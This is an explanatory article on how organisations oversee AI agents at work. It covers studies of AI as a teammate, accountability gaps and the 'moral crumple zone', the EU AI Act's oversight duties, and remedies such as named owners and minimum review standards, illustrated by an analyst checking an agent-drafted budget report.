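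In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who developed ideas for real product problems either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist. Half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4. The table shows how much better the other groups' solutions scored than those of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread).

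| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Baseline | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The AI also helped specialists propose ideas from outside their field. The researchers call the AI a teammate because it supplied some of what a human partner would, but the participants were using a chat assistant and stayed in charge of every step.

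Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to joint work. The researchers assigned 2,310 people to create advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an AI agent, in a shared workspace where both partners could write and edit. In the first version of the paper, people paired with an agent produced 60 percent more per worker. Their text was better, but pairs of humans produced better images. When the researchers showed the advertisements online about five million times, those from the two kinds of team performed similarly overall. The experiment did not focus on how people reviewed the work.

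Giving AI more autonomy doesn't always improve results. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports on 288 researchers in 103 teams who tried to reproduce published social science findings. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some had ChatGPT lead the work. The AI-led teams did worse than the AI-assisted ones, which had no advantage over teams working without AI. Today's agents are far more capable, so the ranking may have changed. But the task resembles the analyst's review, since both involve finding errors in finished work. A result from brainstorming new products may be a poor guide to that review.

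People also react differently when the AI has authority over them. In *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026), the information systems professor Jason Thatcher describes research in which workers pushed back when bots had the power to evaluate them. In the budget example, a department head may be happy for the agent to collect a late figure but object if it rejects one. The agent could instead flag the figure for the analyst, who could decide whether to send it back.

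*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) calls the choice between the two labels "overly simplistic". It argues that "tool" lets an organisation assume that nothing about its work needs to change, while "teammate" suggests that agents and people can fit into the same structures as equals. It recommends that teams agree on which actions only people may take, which spaces agents should stay out of, and who is responsible for an agent's actions. An employer can make these decisions whatever it calls the agent.

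### Who answers for the agent's mistakes

One manager told Wiles and colleagues that nobody would penalise the AI for a mistake, but that the fault was still "on the technology". The researchers call this an accountability wedge, a gap between whom people hold responsible and who can face consequences.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people blame themselves more for a bad outcome when their partner is an AI than when it is a human, perhaps because there is nobody else to blame. In its first study, participants imagined approving loans with either an AI system or a colleague and rated their own responsibility for a bad outcome. In the experiment with managers, those in the full sample assigned themselves 59 percent of the accountability with an AI tool, 58 percent with an AI employee and 56 percent with a human employee. These differences are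 in the predicted direction but too small to distinguish from chance.

Wiles and colleagues also draw on the distinction between formal and real authority made by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision, which comes from taking the initiative and having the information. The analyst has formal authority over the budget report because nothing goes out without their approval. But the agent chose which emails to open and which figures to use, so an analyst who approves the report after a glance has left the real decision to the agent. The analyst can regain some control by opening a few of the sources listed beside the figures.

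A person held responsible without this control can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. An analyst with ten minutes to approve 200 rows and no access to the agent's log would be in this position. The manager who set the deadline and the vendor that supplied the agent may deserve more of the blame.

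European law tries to address both sides of this for some systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
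- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in doing it. A company that gives the job to someone without the time or knowledge to do it would have trouble meeting that standard.

These duties depend on what a system is for, not on whether it is called a "tool" or a "colleague". High-risk uses include recruiting, evaluating workers, assessing people's credit, making some decisions in education, and serving as a safety component of certain regulated products. Preparing a monthly budget report would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would count if the analyst's employer used the same agent to score staff on their performance.

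The high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An organisation with a high-risk system should check which date now applies to it. There is little reason to put off the practical measures until then, since an overseer who can't stop the agent is a problem regardless of the law.

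### Comparing the remedies

Wiles and colleagues recommend a named person who answers for each agent, minimum review standards for important decisions, and rules that prevent requests for another review from replacing careful checking. They didn't test any of these. Each deals with a different part of the problem and could fail in its own way:

| Remedy | What it should prevent | How it could fail | The budget report |
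|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Everyone assuming that someone else, or the agent, is responsible | The owner takes the blame without having the time or access to prevent errors | The analyst owns the report, can read the log and can refuse to send it |
| A minimum review standard | People quietly checking less | Reviewers tick off the listed checks and miss a new kind of error | The analyst opens the sources for 20 rows, including every row with an unusual change |
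| Limits on escalation | Reviewers passing on the whole job | People stop asking for help when they need it | Anyone requesting a second review lists what they checked and which rows they doubt |

Naming an owner for each agent is the easiest remedy to introduce. Wiles told Dunham that every agent should be "owned by a person", who answers for its mistakes. But naming an owner may do little by itself. The managers in the experiment were already signing off on the documents, and those in the subgroup still checked less when an AI employee had supposedly drafted them. The owner also needs a review standard that specifies what to check.

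Limits on escalation need the most care. The stakes in the experiment cut requests for review from 98 to 45 percent in the comparison group, even though managers there caught only about 42 percent of the errors on average. A company that penalises people for asking could easily discourage justified requests. Requiring a specific question is safer. If the analyst asks a colleague whether to use the first or second facilities budget, the colleague can answer in two minutes, and the analyst still has to check the other rows.

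Companies could also reward people for finding errors. But Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research is described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, argue that more reliable AI can make it harder and costlier to motivate people to oversee it. Suppose the analyst gets a $50 bonus for each faulty report they catch, and a careful review always catches the fault. If one report in five is faulty, a careful review earns an average of $10. If the agent improves until only one in fifty is faulty, the average falls to $1, and the company would have to raise the bonus to $500 to provide the same incentive. Planting a few known errors, as in the test of the analyst's own reviewing, would give people more errors to find.

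*Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents "more like employees", with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. This advice contradicts the points above less than it appears to, because Fuller also wants people to remain responsible for oversight and risk. A written role and regular evaluation would help the analyst whether or not the agent has a human name. Kropp, the BCG researcher, told Rogelberg that companies may still name their agents and put them on the chart, as long as they manage the effect on everyone else's behaviour.

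A company that keeps the chart can put the owner's name in the same box as the agent's. The report could open with a line like "Prepared by the analyst using an AI agent", which accurately describes both the work and the responsibility for it. The label made little difference on average, so the wording deserves a few minutes' thought and the review standard deserves most of the effort.
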